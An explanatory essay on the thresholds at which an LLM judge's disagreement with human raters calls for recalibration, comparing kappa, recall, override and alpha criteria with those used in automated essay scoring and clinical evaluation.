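# When to recalibrate an LLM judge: thresholds for its disagreement with human raters

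## What is compared and what recalibration changes

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. Its operator supplies a prompt, a rubric (the written criteria for a good answer) and the item to grade, and the model returns a verdict, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use these judges because people cannot read everything a deployed system produces. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Netflix, where a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of short texts a week explaining why the service recommends a film or series. Three judges graded the texts, one for each mandatory criterion. When a text failed, the system sent it back to the generating model with the judge's reason, up to three times, and dropped it if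 it still failed.

At Netflix the judge's verdict determines what happens to each item, but in other settings only the total matters. For example, a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may simply report the share of answers that the judge marks correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines this common practice in detail.

In either use, the developer needs to know whether the judge's verdicts match what people would have decided. To find out, the developer has human raters label a sample of items under the same rubric, then compares their labels with the verdicts item by item. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, suggests 30 to 50 items, with a written reason for each label. During its tests, the Netflix team had at least three raters label each of about 300 texts every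 week and took the majority label as the reference. If the verdicts and reference labels differ on too many items, the team has to do something about the judge, and how many is too many depends first on what the team is counting.

### Two kinds of human disagreement

"Human disagreement" can refer to two quantities. Judge–human disagreement is the share of sampled items on which the judge's verdict differs from the human reference label. Human–human disagreement is how much human raters differ from each other on the same items.

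In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge disagreed with human annotators and how often the annotators disagreed with each other. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, and its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given rule. Six annotators, working in pairs, labelled 90 replies, so each reply had two human labels. The judge differed from an individual annotator in 24 of 180 comparisons (13.3%), and the two annotators differed from each other on 10 of 90 replies (11.1%). Because these rates are close, the judge's 13.3% looks more like the ordinary spread of opinion about what breaks the rule than an error rate, though 90 replies are too few to show that the two rates are equal.

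The measured disagreement also depends on which human labels the judge is compared with. On one set of 30 replies, the same judge verdicts differed from one annotator's labels three times and from the other's seven times. Developers often avoid this problem by merging the labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, compares its judges with labels aggregated from five experts. Merging gives each item a single label but hides how close the vote was. A verdict that one rater shares and two oppose counts as wrong, just as if all three had opposed it. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, and they treat the human label as the truth.

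This is why teams are advised to measure agreement among the raters first. Chrome for Developers tells teams to refine the rubric until their experts agree with each other at a kappa of at least 0.61 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, defined below) before testing the judge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, also ask for a baseline of agreement between experts before the judge is compared with them. If two specialists read a rubric differently, no change to the judge can make its verdicts match both of theirs.

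### Four counts and four measures

With pass/fail verdicts, every sampled item falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of items in each cell, and *n* is the total.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | *a* | *b* |
| Humans fail | *c* | *d* |

The *c* items are false passes: the judge passes them and the human reference fails them. Three measures follow directly.

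- Disagreement rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*
- Pass-recall = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of human-passed items that the judge also passes
- Fail-recall = *d* / (*c* + *d*), the share of human-failed items that the judge also fails

Kong and colleagues use the same two recall formulas under the names "recall" and "specificity".

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds the level that two raters would reach by chance. In the two-category form that *Beyond kappa* sets out, the observed agreement Pₒ is (*a* + *d*) / *n*. The chance agreement Pₑ is the share that humans pass times the share that the judge passes, plus the share that humans fail times the share that the judge fails. Then

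κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In a hypothetical sample of 200 items, humans pass 160 and fail 40. The judge passes 150 of the 160 and fails 20 of the 40. It has rejected 10 good items and passed 20 bad ones, so disagreement is 30/200, or 15%. Since the judge passes 170 items, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), about 0.48. Pass-recall, the share of good items the judge passes, is 94%, and fail-recall, the share of bad items it fails, is 50%.

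A second judge is tested on 100 items that humans passed and 100 that they failed, and it makes 15 errors in each group. Disagreement is again 15%, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.70. Fail-recall is 85%. A rule that triggers recalibration at 15% disagreement treats the two judges alike, although the first misses half of the bad items and the second misses about one in seven.

The gap in kappa has two causes, and another example separates them. If the judge with 85% recall on both good and bad items grades the 160/40 sample, it rejects 24 good items and passes 6 bad ones, again making 30 errors.

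| | Lenient judge, 160/40 sample | Symmetric judge, 160/40 sample | Symmetric judge, 100/100 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items rejected | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| Bad items passed | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Disagreement rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pass-recall | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| Fail-recall | 50% | 85% | 85% |

About half of the drop from 0.70 to 0.48 comes from the change in the mix of items and would occur even with the same judge. The rest occurs because the lenient judge passes bad items.

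### What the pass rate does to the figures

Kappa falls as one label comes to dominate, because two raters who both say "pass" most of the time will often agree by chance. If humans pass 95% of items, the symmetric judge's kappa drops to 0.31, while its disagreement rate and both recalls do not change. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 when those agreements are 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no", but 0.77 when they are split 27 to 26. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can be negative in very lopsided tables even when observed agreement is high.

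Published results for LLM judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. The judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.51, agreed with the reference on 85% of items. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, the average gap was only 10 points. Converting between kappa and a disagreement rate therefore requires knowing how often each label occurs.

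The disagreement rate has its own dependence on the mix. It is a weighted average of the two kinds of error:

disagreement = share humans pass × (1 − pass-recall) + share humans fail × (1 − fail-recall).

With both recalls held constant, the lenient judge's disagreement rate is 15% when humans pass 80% of items, 28% when they pass half, and 8% when they pass 95%. The rate therefore rises when the graded product gets worse and falls when it improves, even though the judge hasn't changed.

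The composition of the sample matters for the same reason. About 54% of the roughly 900 labelled texts in the Netflix benchmark were fails, but failures were far rarer among freshly generated texts. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark near balance because fail-recall can only be measured on failed items, and a random sample of 200 from a product with a 95% pass rate contains about ten. The benchmark figures therefore describe agreement on a balanced and deliberately difficult set, and a developer cannot compare them with a disagreement rate from live traffic.

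A high pass rate can also hide a useless judge. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a "lazy judge" that passes everything. On data with 90% passes, it disagrees with the humans on only 10% of items, which is within a 15% limit, but its kappa and fail-recall are both zero. Real judges can show a similar bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models grade feedback on 366 buggy student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the incorrect cases. A judge with exactly those two rates would disagree with the reference on about 11% of items if 90% of the items were correct.

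### Admission, recalibration and escalation

A threshold can determine whether to deploy a judge, when a deployed judge needs attention, or how to handle a single item.

An admission threshold applies before a judge is put into use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied two such thresholds to 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those also passed a comparison of their kappa with the average human–human kappa of 0.801. In healthcare, Li and colleagues recommend against using a judge whose scores vary by 5% or more when the same content appears in a different order.

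A recalibration trigger is a rule, set in advance, that later starts a review or a change when a measured value crosses a threshold. The MedJUDGE framework includes two: a formal review when people override more than about 15% of the judge's verdicts, and an alert when results on a fixed set of reference cases deviate by more than 5% from their baseline. An override rate is similar to judge–human disagreement but not the same, because a person who overrules a verdict has normally seen it first. Other triggers use an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the judge scores again at intervals, as in *Who Drifted* (2026). Some rules involve no measurement. For example, Chrome for Developers advises teams to realign a judge whenever they update the underlying model or fundamentally change the application's features.

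Admission and recalibration should have different thresholds. A judge that enters service with exactly 85% agreement is already at a recalibration threshold of 15% disagreement on its first day, before anything has changed.

An escalation threshold applies to one item at a time and is usually based on the judge's confidence in its own verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict. If the largest probability is high enough, the system accepts the verdict; otherwise it sends the item to a stronger and more expensive model. In the main test, the system escalated 31% of 1,610 items. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) had shown how a user can set a desired level of human agreement and have the system accept only verdicts confident enough to guarantee it. Both systems escalate to stronger models, but a developer can use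 the same kind of rule to send doubtful items to a person. Frequent escalation is normal, whereas a recalibration trigger that fired on 31% of its checks would suggest a bad judge or a bad trigger.

### Recalibration, correction and stated confidence

Recalibration means changing the judge's prompt, rubric, examples, cut-off or model so that its verdicts match human labels better. Netflix changes the rubric and keeps the rest of the prompt constant. A second language model proposes the new rubric after receiving the cases where judge and rater disagreed and those where both said "fail" for different reasons. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live. Sometimes the team's writers also revise the labelling guidelines, which instruct both the human raters and the judge. A lower disagreement rate afterwards may then be partly due to changes in how the raters label.

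Correction adjusts a reported result for the judge's known error rates without changing the judge. The lenient judge in the worked example passes 170 of 200 items, a pass rate of 85%, where humans would have found 80%. Correction can bring the reported figure back to 80%, but the judge still passes the 20 bad items. That matters a great deal when the judge is used as a gate, though not when it is used to compare two model versions. On the balanced sample, the symmetric judge passes 100 items, as many as the humans do, because its 15 errors in each direction cancel. Correction would not change that total, even though 30 of the verdicts are wrong.

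Papers use "calibration" and "recalibration" to mean different things. Lee and colleagues call the human-labelled sample used for a correction a "calibration dataset", and Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* also uses "calibration" for adjusting the total. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, instead use "recalibration" to mean making a judge's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the cases with a stated probability of 0.8 are correct.

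Adjusting confidence in this sense can leave every verdict unchanged. Temperature scaling, one of the methods that Afrin and Shihab test, divides the log-odds of every stated probability by the same constant. This keeps a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, so if the pass mark is 0.5, no verdict changes, and the disagreement rate, kappa and both recalls stay the same. A judge that stated 0.95 but was right 80% of the time can end up stating 0.80 while making the same mistakes.

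The adjustment does matter at the escalation threshold. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence, but their accuracy was well below that. A rule that accepts every verdict above 90% confidence would accept many of their errors without further review.

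## The case for a fixed threshold and where the numbers come from

The simplest recalibration trigger is a fixed threshold, such as 15% disagreement, that does not depend on the task, the sample or the raters. There are good reasons to have such a rule, but the evidence for any particular number is much weaker.

### Committing in advance

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that the team chooses it before seeing the result. Recalibration takes work and can delay a release, so people who have just measured a bad figure have a reason to find it acceptable. They can report raw agreement, which is usually higher, instead of kappa. They can decide that some items were too ambiguous to count, or reread the items where judge and rater differed and conclude that the rater was wrong.

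Suppose a sample of 100 items has 18 disagreements. The team rereads those 18, decides that the rater made a mistake on four, and reports 14%, just under a 15% limit. All four corrections may be right, but the team has not reread the 82 items where the judge and rater agreed, and both may be wrong on some of those. Correcting labels only on the disagreements can lower the rate but never raise it. A rule written in advance can prevent this bias by requiring the team to reread a random share of the agreements too.

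Two studies show how much the timing matters. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving user interfaces. The judge was too lenient at first, with a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence to ask for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the majority human vote from 0.40 to 0.48. The paper calls this only "moderate" agreement but argues that absolute thresholds understate the judge's quality, because agreement among experts is only 0.724. The judge reaches about two-thirds of that figure, and the paper accepts it as a practical substitute. Comparing the judge with experts is reasonable, but it does not establish when to stop adjusting the judge. The original kappa of 0.40 was already 55% of the human figure, and the ratio does not show whether 55% is too low.

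*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat the parties to international conflicts, registered in advance that it would mainly test whether each judge agrees with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other. Two annotators scored 50 pairs of texts on five dimensions without seeing the judges' scores. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.75. Agreement between the judges and the annotators was lower, by 0.25 for Claude and 0.42 for GLM-4.7. The study also recorded how often scores came within one point of each other, a more forgiving measure that it could have made its main result if it hadn't registered the comparison.

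A fixed threshold is also easy to audit and needs fewer labels. An outside reviewer needs only the threshold, the date the team set it and the stored labels. One label per item is enough, whereas a threshold that depends on human–human disagreement needs at least two. Netflix's three raters per text produce about 900 labels a week, and a fixed threshold would work with 300. The comparison can also run automatically. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran LLM judges inside the pipelines that test and release their software, and such a pipeline can block a release when a figure crosses a limit. People still have to respect the block, and *The Eval Automation Trap*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, advises giving each trigger an owner with the authority to interrupt a release.

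Even a crude threshold can catch a very bad judge. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a telecom system that turns questions into database queries. Its judge, gpt-4o-mini, was already in production, but its kappa with human raters was 0.04, which is barely better than chance and would have failed any kappa threshold in common use. Prompt changes raised kappa to at most 0.37, while a different model reached 0.72.

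Much of this argument applies to any rule that a team states in advance, even one whose limit varies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends setting the acceptable level of agreement beforehand but choosing it to suit the domain. Kong and colleagues went further and committed to a formula whose limit changes every week with the raters' disagreement. They describe this limit as "deliberately not a fixed threshold".

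A fixed threshold takes few resources to apply and gives some protection against bad labelling, because it doesn't become more lenient when raters disagree. Under a rule that does, careless raters can make a judge look acceptable.

### MedJUDGE's 15% and 5%

Li and colleagues based MedJUDGE, their framework for healthcare judges, on gaps they found in a review of 49 studies, selected from 11,727 records. Thirteen of the studies used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only one study had put its system into production, and the review lists no agreement figure for it. None of the 49 tested whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time. The studies therefore could not show how far a judge typically drifts, or when drift starts to cause harm.

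Li and colleagues introduce the 15% override trigger with the words "such as" and give no derivation or citation. They also do not specify the period, the minimum number of cases or which cases count. Elsewhere in the paper, they assume a 15% error rate for each judge in a worked example, but they do not connect the two figures.

The 5% alert on reference cases has no derivation either, and it is ambiguous. From a baseline kappa of 0.50, a drop of five points gives 0.45, while a drop of 5% gives 0.475.

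Li and colleagues explain some of the framework's other cut-offs in more detail.

| Cut-off in MedJUDGE | Use | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides above 15% | Formal review of a deployed judge | None |
| Deviation above 5% on reference cases | Alert for a deployed judge | None |
| Score variance below 5% when order or format changes | Admission | Good judges barely react to order; tolerances in clinical quality assurance |
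| Correlation with answer length below 0.2 | Admission | Midpoint of the statistician Jacob Cohen's range for a small effect |
| System error below 30% | Lowest-risk uses | Physicians' disagreement with each other, about 27% |
| System error below 10% or 5% | Higher-risk uses | Tightened from 30% as risk rises |

They call the three admission criteria "empirically motivated starting points rather than validated standards" and say that the numbers need testing across clinical tasks. They give a similar warning about the limits on system error. They don't mention the 15% and 5% triggers in either warning, but in their list of limitations they describe every requirement in the framework as a hypothesis still to be tested.

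The cut-offs that Li and colleagues explain also involve some debatable choices. They based the 30% limit on HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians' agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. They subtracted the top of that range from 1, which gives 0.27, and rounded up. The bottom of the range would have given 0.43. The HealthBench figures are also F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so subtracting them from 1 does not give the share of items on which two physicians disagree. Li and colleagues support the 5% limit on order and format by pointing to clinical quality assurance, where tolerances depend on the consequences of an error, but they apply the same 5% at every level of risk.

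The triggers also fit poorly with the limits on system error. The framework requires system error below 5% for the riskiest uses. If reviewers overrode 14% of a single judge's verdicts and were usually right to do so, the judge's error would be well over that limit, but the override rate would not trigger a review.

In the review, agreement between judges and experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as checking documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured tasks such as assessing summaries, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges are only a rough guide because they combine different measures, but a single threshold of 0.80 would pass every judge in the structured group and fail every judge in the other two. It would mostly sort judges by the difficulty of their task, since physicians also agree less with each other on complex reasoning.

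### Overrides and blind disagreement

MedJUDGE's 15% is a limit on how often people override the judge's verdicts, not on how often raters disagree with it. A person has to see a verdict before overriding it, and seeing it can change what they decide. To measure disagreement, a rater labels each item without knowing the judge's verdict.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured this influence with expert annotators who assigned topics to transcripts. Their annotations matched the language model's by 43.9% on average when they worked alone and by 71.5% when they could see its suggestions, so the mismatch fell by about half, from 56.1% to 28.5%. The study concludes that the suggestions anchored the experts, though some of the rise may have come from suggestions reminding them of topics that really were in the transcripts. Either way, counting overrides would have missed about half of the disagreement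 measured when the experts worked alone.

If the same ratio held for an LLM judge, a 15% override rate would correspond to a blind disagreement rate of about 30%. The ratio may be quite different for pass/fail verdicts, because two people can differ in many more ways when they assign topics.

Case selection can push the override rate in the other direction. Reviewers often see items a user complained about or another check flagged, and a judge is more likely to be wrong on those. *Poli-Bias* gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Claude's weighted kappa with the annotators was 0.69 on the half of the sample drawn uniformly and 0.24 on the half chosen for disagreement. The annotators' agreement with each other fell much less, from 0.81 to 0.67.

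An override rate, like the disagreement rate, depends on the mix of cases, even when people review every decision. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge across India's regions, GPT-4o made preliminary decisions about whether answers agreed, and human annotators could override them. They overrode 7.6% of 2,540 decisions about answers within a region but 28.9% of 2,197 decisions about answers from different regions. With a third, much smaller group included, the overall rate was 17.7%, which would exceed MedJUDGE's 15% threshold. If cross-region comparisons had made up less than about 35% of the two main groups, their combined rate would have been below 15%, even if the rate within each group had not changed.

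The overall override rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Within regions, the annotators added agreement 96 times and removed it 98 times. Across regions, they added it twice and removed it 634 times, because GPT-4o repeatedly reported agreement that was not there. A consistent error like that is a much clearer reason to change the prompt than errors that are split evenly between the two directions.

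Overrides are still worth counting, because doing so takes no extra work where people already review verdicts. But a team that wants to keep judge–human disagreement below 15% needs a random sample that raters label blind.

### The kappa and alpha bands

Many thresholds for LLM judges come from older work on agreement between human observers. The most common source is *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which is mainly about statistical tests for observer agreement. On its scale, a kappa below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Chrome for Developers sets a minimum of 0.61 for agreement between experts, which is the bottom of the "substantial" band. Huang and colleagues also describe their judge's kappa of 0.71 as substantial.

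Landis and Koch described the divisions between these bands as completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which applied the scale to a questionnaire for child-care centres. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that the scale has been cited more than 92,000 times but is based on Landis and Koch's personal experience. They proposed it for tables with two raters and two categories, and researchers now apply it to many other measures and designs.

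The number of categories alone can change kappa's label. If two raters are each right 85% of the time, make errors independently and use equally common categories, their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two categories and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten. Kappa rises because chance agreement falls from 50% to 10%.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against using labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" at all. It argues that an agreement level of 0.70 might be acceptable for the heart rates of recreational runners but probably not in medicine. The same data can also get different labels depending on the statistic, and the labels usually don't reflect the uncertainty of the estimate.

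The figures 0.80 and 0.667 come from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a measure called alpha for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and images. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In his textbook, Krippendorff suggests relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He also says the choice should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, has a table based on his 2019 edition with three possible minimums, 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900. The researcher chooses a minimum and a significance level, then reads the sample size from the table.

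Krippendorff's minimums were developed for a different situation from checking an LLM judge. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe trained human observers who turn material into data, and a researcher who must show that the data are reliable before drawing conclusions. No observer's labels serve as the reference for the others. A team checking an LLM judge treats the human label as correct, and the judge may then grade thousands of items that nobody else checks. Krippendorff's minimums may be too low for that use, or unnecessarily high if the team only wants to know which of two chatbots is better.

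Thresholds for correlation have similar origins. *Judge's Verdict* took its cut-off of 0.80 from a published convention that calls correlations of 0.80 and above "very strong", while *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives 0.7 as an example. A high correlation does not guarantee that the scores match. For example, a judge that rates every answer one point higher than the human raters do has a perfect correlation with their scores.

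### Numbers in practitioner guides

Practitioner guides turn such figures into instructions. *Judge and rubric calibration* recommends a monthly check on 50 to 200 cases and gives one set of bands for both kappa and alpha. Above 0.80 the team can continue as before, and below 0.40 it should stop relying on the scores. The guide gives no derivation for these bands. It acknowledges that some judges cannot reach 0.80 and advises finding out what level is achievable. The table below applies the bands to three of the judges described above. Krippendorff's minimums are for alpha, so applying them to kappa is only an approximation.

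| Scale | Kappa 0.71 (chatbot replies) | Kappa 0.48 (interface suggestions) | Kappa 0.04 (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Substantial | Moderate | Slight |
| Krippendorff's minimums | Tentative conclusions only | Too low | Too low |
| *Judge and rubric calibration* | Refine the rubric where judge and raters differ | Refine substantially, consider another model | Major overhaul |

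The judge with a kappa of 0.71 differed from individual annotators in 13.3% of comparisons, so a 15% disagreement limit would not trigger recalibration, but under the guide's bands the team would start work on the rubric. The two scales lead to the same decision only for the database judge, whose failure was obvious without them.

Other guides use different measures. An example from Langfuse, a platform for evaluating AI applications, requires a judge to identify at least 90% of the cases in each class correctly. The judge in the example detects whether a customer's conversation was escalated to a human. It identified 13 of 14 escalations (93%) and all 21 other conversations correctly. One more missed escalation would have lowered the 93% to 86%, and the judge would have failed. *The Eval Automation Trap* tells teams to recalibrate if drift since the last quarterly review exceeds 5%, but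 doesn't say how to measure drift. Neither guide explains where its number comes from.

### Whether triggers improve decisions

No published study appears to compare a team's decisions or outcomes with and without a recalibration trigger. Such a study could replay a year of production data with human labels, apply the trigger to one copy and not the other, and count false passes, wrong release decisions and hours spent on reviews. Without one, the case for triggers rests on the reasoning about advance commitment and on examples such as the database judge.

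Netflix came close to testing its rule by running it during a large online experiment. But Kong and colleagues report that the judge stayed within its limits on every measure in every weekly sample, so the rule never led to a change. The people reading the samples did find recurring faults that called for changes to the rubric. A numerical trigger would have missed these faults, which did not necessarily affect the agreement figures.

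*Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes software for monitoring AI systems' compliance with regulations. It includes a working drift detector, which its authors have not yet validated on production data. They ran a small test of what might follow an alert, adding five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four judges and checking them on 44 cases. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three judges and barely changed for the fourth, which improved by 44 points on one criterion but fell by 30 on another, human oversight. These figures are very uncertain with so few cases, but they show that changing a judge in response to a correct alert can make it worse on some criteria.

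## Fixed thresholds in essay scoring and clinical prediction

Long before LLM judges existed, testing companies and hospitals had to decide how large a mismatch to accept before refitting a model. Testing companies compare essay scores from software with scores from human raters. Hospitals compare a statistical model's predictions of risks, such as death after surgery, with what happens to the patients.

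### Criteria for essay-scoring engines

An essay-scoring engine is a statistical model trained on responses that people have already scored. The best-known criteria for such engines come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, and they wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which an engine complements human scoring. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, three numbers from the framework are in wide use:

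- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The weighted kappa between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two humans.
- The mean machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the mean human score.

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

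Casabianca and colleagues explain the first limit, a correlation of 0.70, as the point where the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49) and the rest is error. This doesn't explain why half is enough, and they give no reason for the other two limits.

The 0.10 limit is more lenient than it looks, because a good engine can agree with a rater better than a second rater does. One person's score contains random error, and an engine trained on many people's scores averages much of it out. Casabianca and colleagues use a standard formula for this, in which the "true score" is the average that a response would get from many raters:

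correlation of machine with one rater = correlation of machine with true score × √(correlation between two raters).

On one item in their data, two raters' scores correlated at 0.82 and the engine's scores correlated with the true score at 0.99, so the engine's correlation with a single rater should be about 0.90. If the 0.10 limit is applied to correlations, that figure could fall to 0.73 and the engine would still pass. Its scores would then explain less than two-thirds of the variance in true scores, when they had explained nearly all of it. A limit that is reasonable for approving an engine can therefore miss a large decline later.

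Casabianca and colleagues examined an alternative measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, that compares the engine with the true score directly:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores).

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction. PRMSE can reveal a problem that the usual criteria miss. One item had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of only 0.01, both well within the limits, but its PRMSE was 0.25. However, estimating PRMSE requires some responses with more than one human score.

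There was no accepted cut-off for PRMSE, so the researchers looked for one by measuring how scoring errors affected test results. Using data from 11,532 people who took an English test, they made the engine's scores on one writing item worse in several ways, such as adding noise or shifting the average, and recalculated the results each time. The item was worth 2 of the test's 43 points, so even serious errors on it could have only a limited effect on the total. They also tried shorter versions of the test, where the item counted for more. The guidelines they propose depend on the test's length and stakes. MedJUDGE's 15% trigger is not based on a comparable analysis.

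### When machine and rater differ on one essay

Testing companies also set limits for individual essays. According to ETS, its researcher Brent Bridgeman proposed in 2004 using the machine's score to check a single human rater. Paying raters is a large expense that adds to test fees, and with this check most essays need only one rater.

For the GRE, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*) used a discrepancy threshold of 0.5 points between a human rater's score and that of e-rater, ETS's scoring engine. The e-rater score is used only to check the rater's and never counts towards the result. If the rater gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.3, the rater's 4 stands. If e-rater gives it 4.7, a second person scores the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation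 of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*).

In the TOEFL exam, e-rater's score can count toward the final score. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended that it count if it is within 1.5 points of the human score on the independent task, where candidates argue for an opinion, or within 1.0 on the integrated task, where they write about a text and a lecture. E-rater therefore had three different limits, depending on the task and on how the exam used its score.

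Such a rule can hide a fault in the engine. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), researchers deliberately biased the GRE model to imitate training on a weaker group of test takers. The need for second human scores rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score also rose, probably because more essays received a second human score. The increase in second scores revealed the fault, but anyone watching only agreement on the final scores would have thought the system had improved.

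A team that escalates an LLM judge's doubtful items to people can monitor the escalation rate for the same reason. But the GRE rule compared the engine's score with a person's on every essay. If escalation depends instead on the judge's own confidence, the rate may not rise when the judge becomes biased but its confidence scores stay high.

### The Texas hybrid system

Texas combines both kinds of limit in its school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 24 reading and writing items (16 short-answer and 8 essay) and about 9.7 million responses. An engine built by Cambium Assessment scored every response. The engine alone produced 71.8% of the final scores, and people supplied the rest.

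A response went to a person for one of three reasons:

- It was in a random sample of about 10%.
- The engine flagged something unusual, such as words it had not seen in training.
- The engine's confidence was in the lowest 10%. A separate model, trained on human scores, estimated how likely the engine's score was to match a person's.

Raters did not see the engine's score, so the random sample, unlike the override rates discussed earlier, measures blind disagreement. A second person scored all of the essays and a quarter of the short answers that went to raters. When a person scored a response, the person's score became final.

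For short answers, Texas used the 0.10 and 0.15 limits from Williamson and colleagues. It also required the engine's rate of exact agreement with the human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human raters. This figure came from a 2015 document by PARCC, a group of US states that developed tests together. For the essays' total scores, which have no second human total to compare with, Texas required a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 and kept the 0.15 limit on the mean.

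All 24 items met these criteria on the full random sample. For short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two raters matched each other 84.8% of the time. A fixed limit of 15% disagreement would have given very different results.

| Items | Human–human disagreement | Engine–human disagreement | Items within a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers worth 1 point | 3–10% | 2–7% | All 8 |
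| Short answers worth 2 points | 16–32% | 18–28% | None of 8 |
| Essays, total scores | No comparable figure | 39–51% | None of 8 |

The engine would have failed on every two-point item, but so would the human raters. Much of the difference comes from the scale, since two scorers can disagree in more ways when there are more possible scores. On the essays, the engine matched the raters' scores exactly only about half the time, but most differences were one point, and weighted kappa was between 0.81 and 0.92.

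One grade 10 item passed or failed depending on the sample. On 1,919 responses that Cambium had held back when fitting the engine, exact agreement was 77.0%, compared with 84.1% between raters, and the 7.1-point gap exceeded the 5.25-point limit. On the full random sample of about 45,000, the gap was 4.6 points and the item passed. However, Cambium had used about a quarter of those responses to fit the engine, which can make a model look better than it is. Anyone setting a trigger therefore needs to specify which sample it applies to before seeing the results.

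A relative limit depends on how often the human raters agree with each other. The engine for a grade 4 item passed although it exactly matched the human raters on only 72.6% of held-back responses, because those raters agreed with each other 67.9% of the time. The grade 10 engine matched people more often but failed because the raters for that item were unusually consistent.

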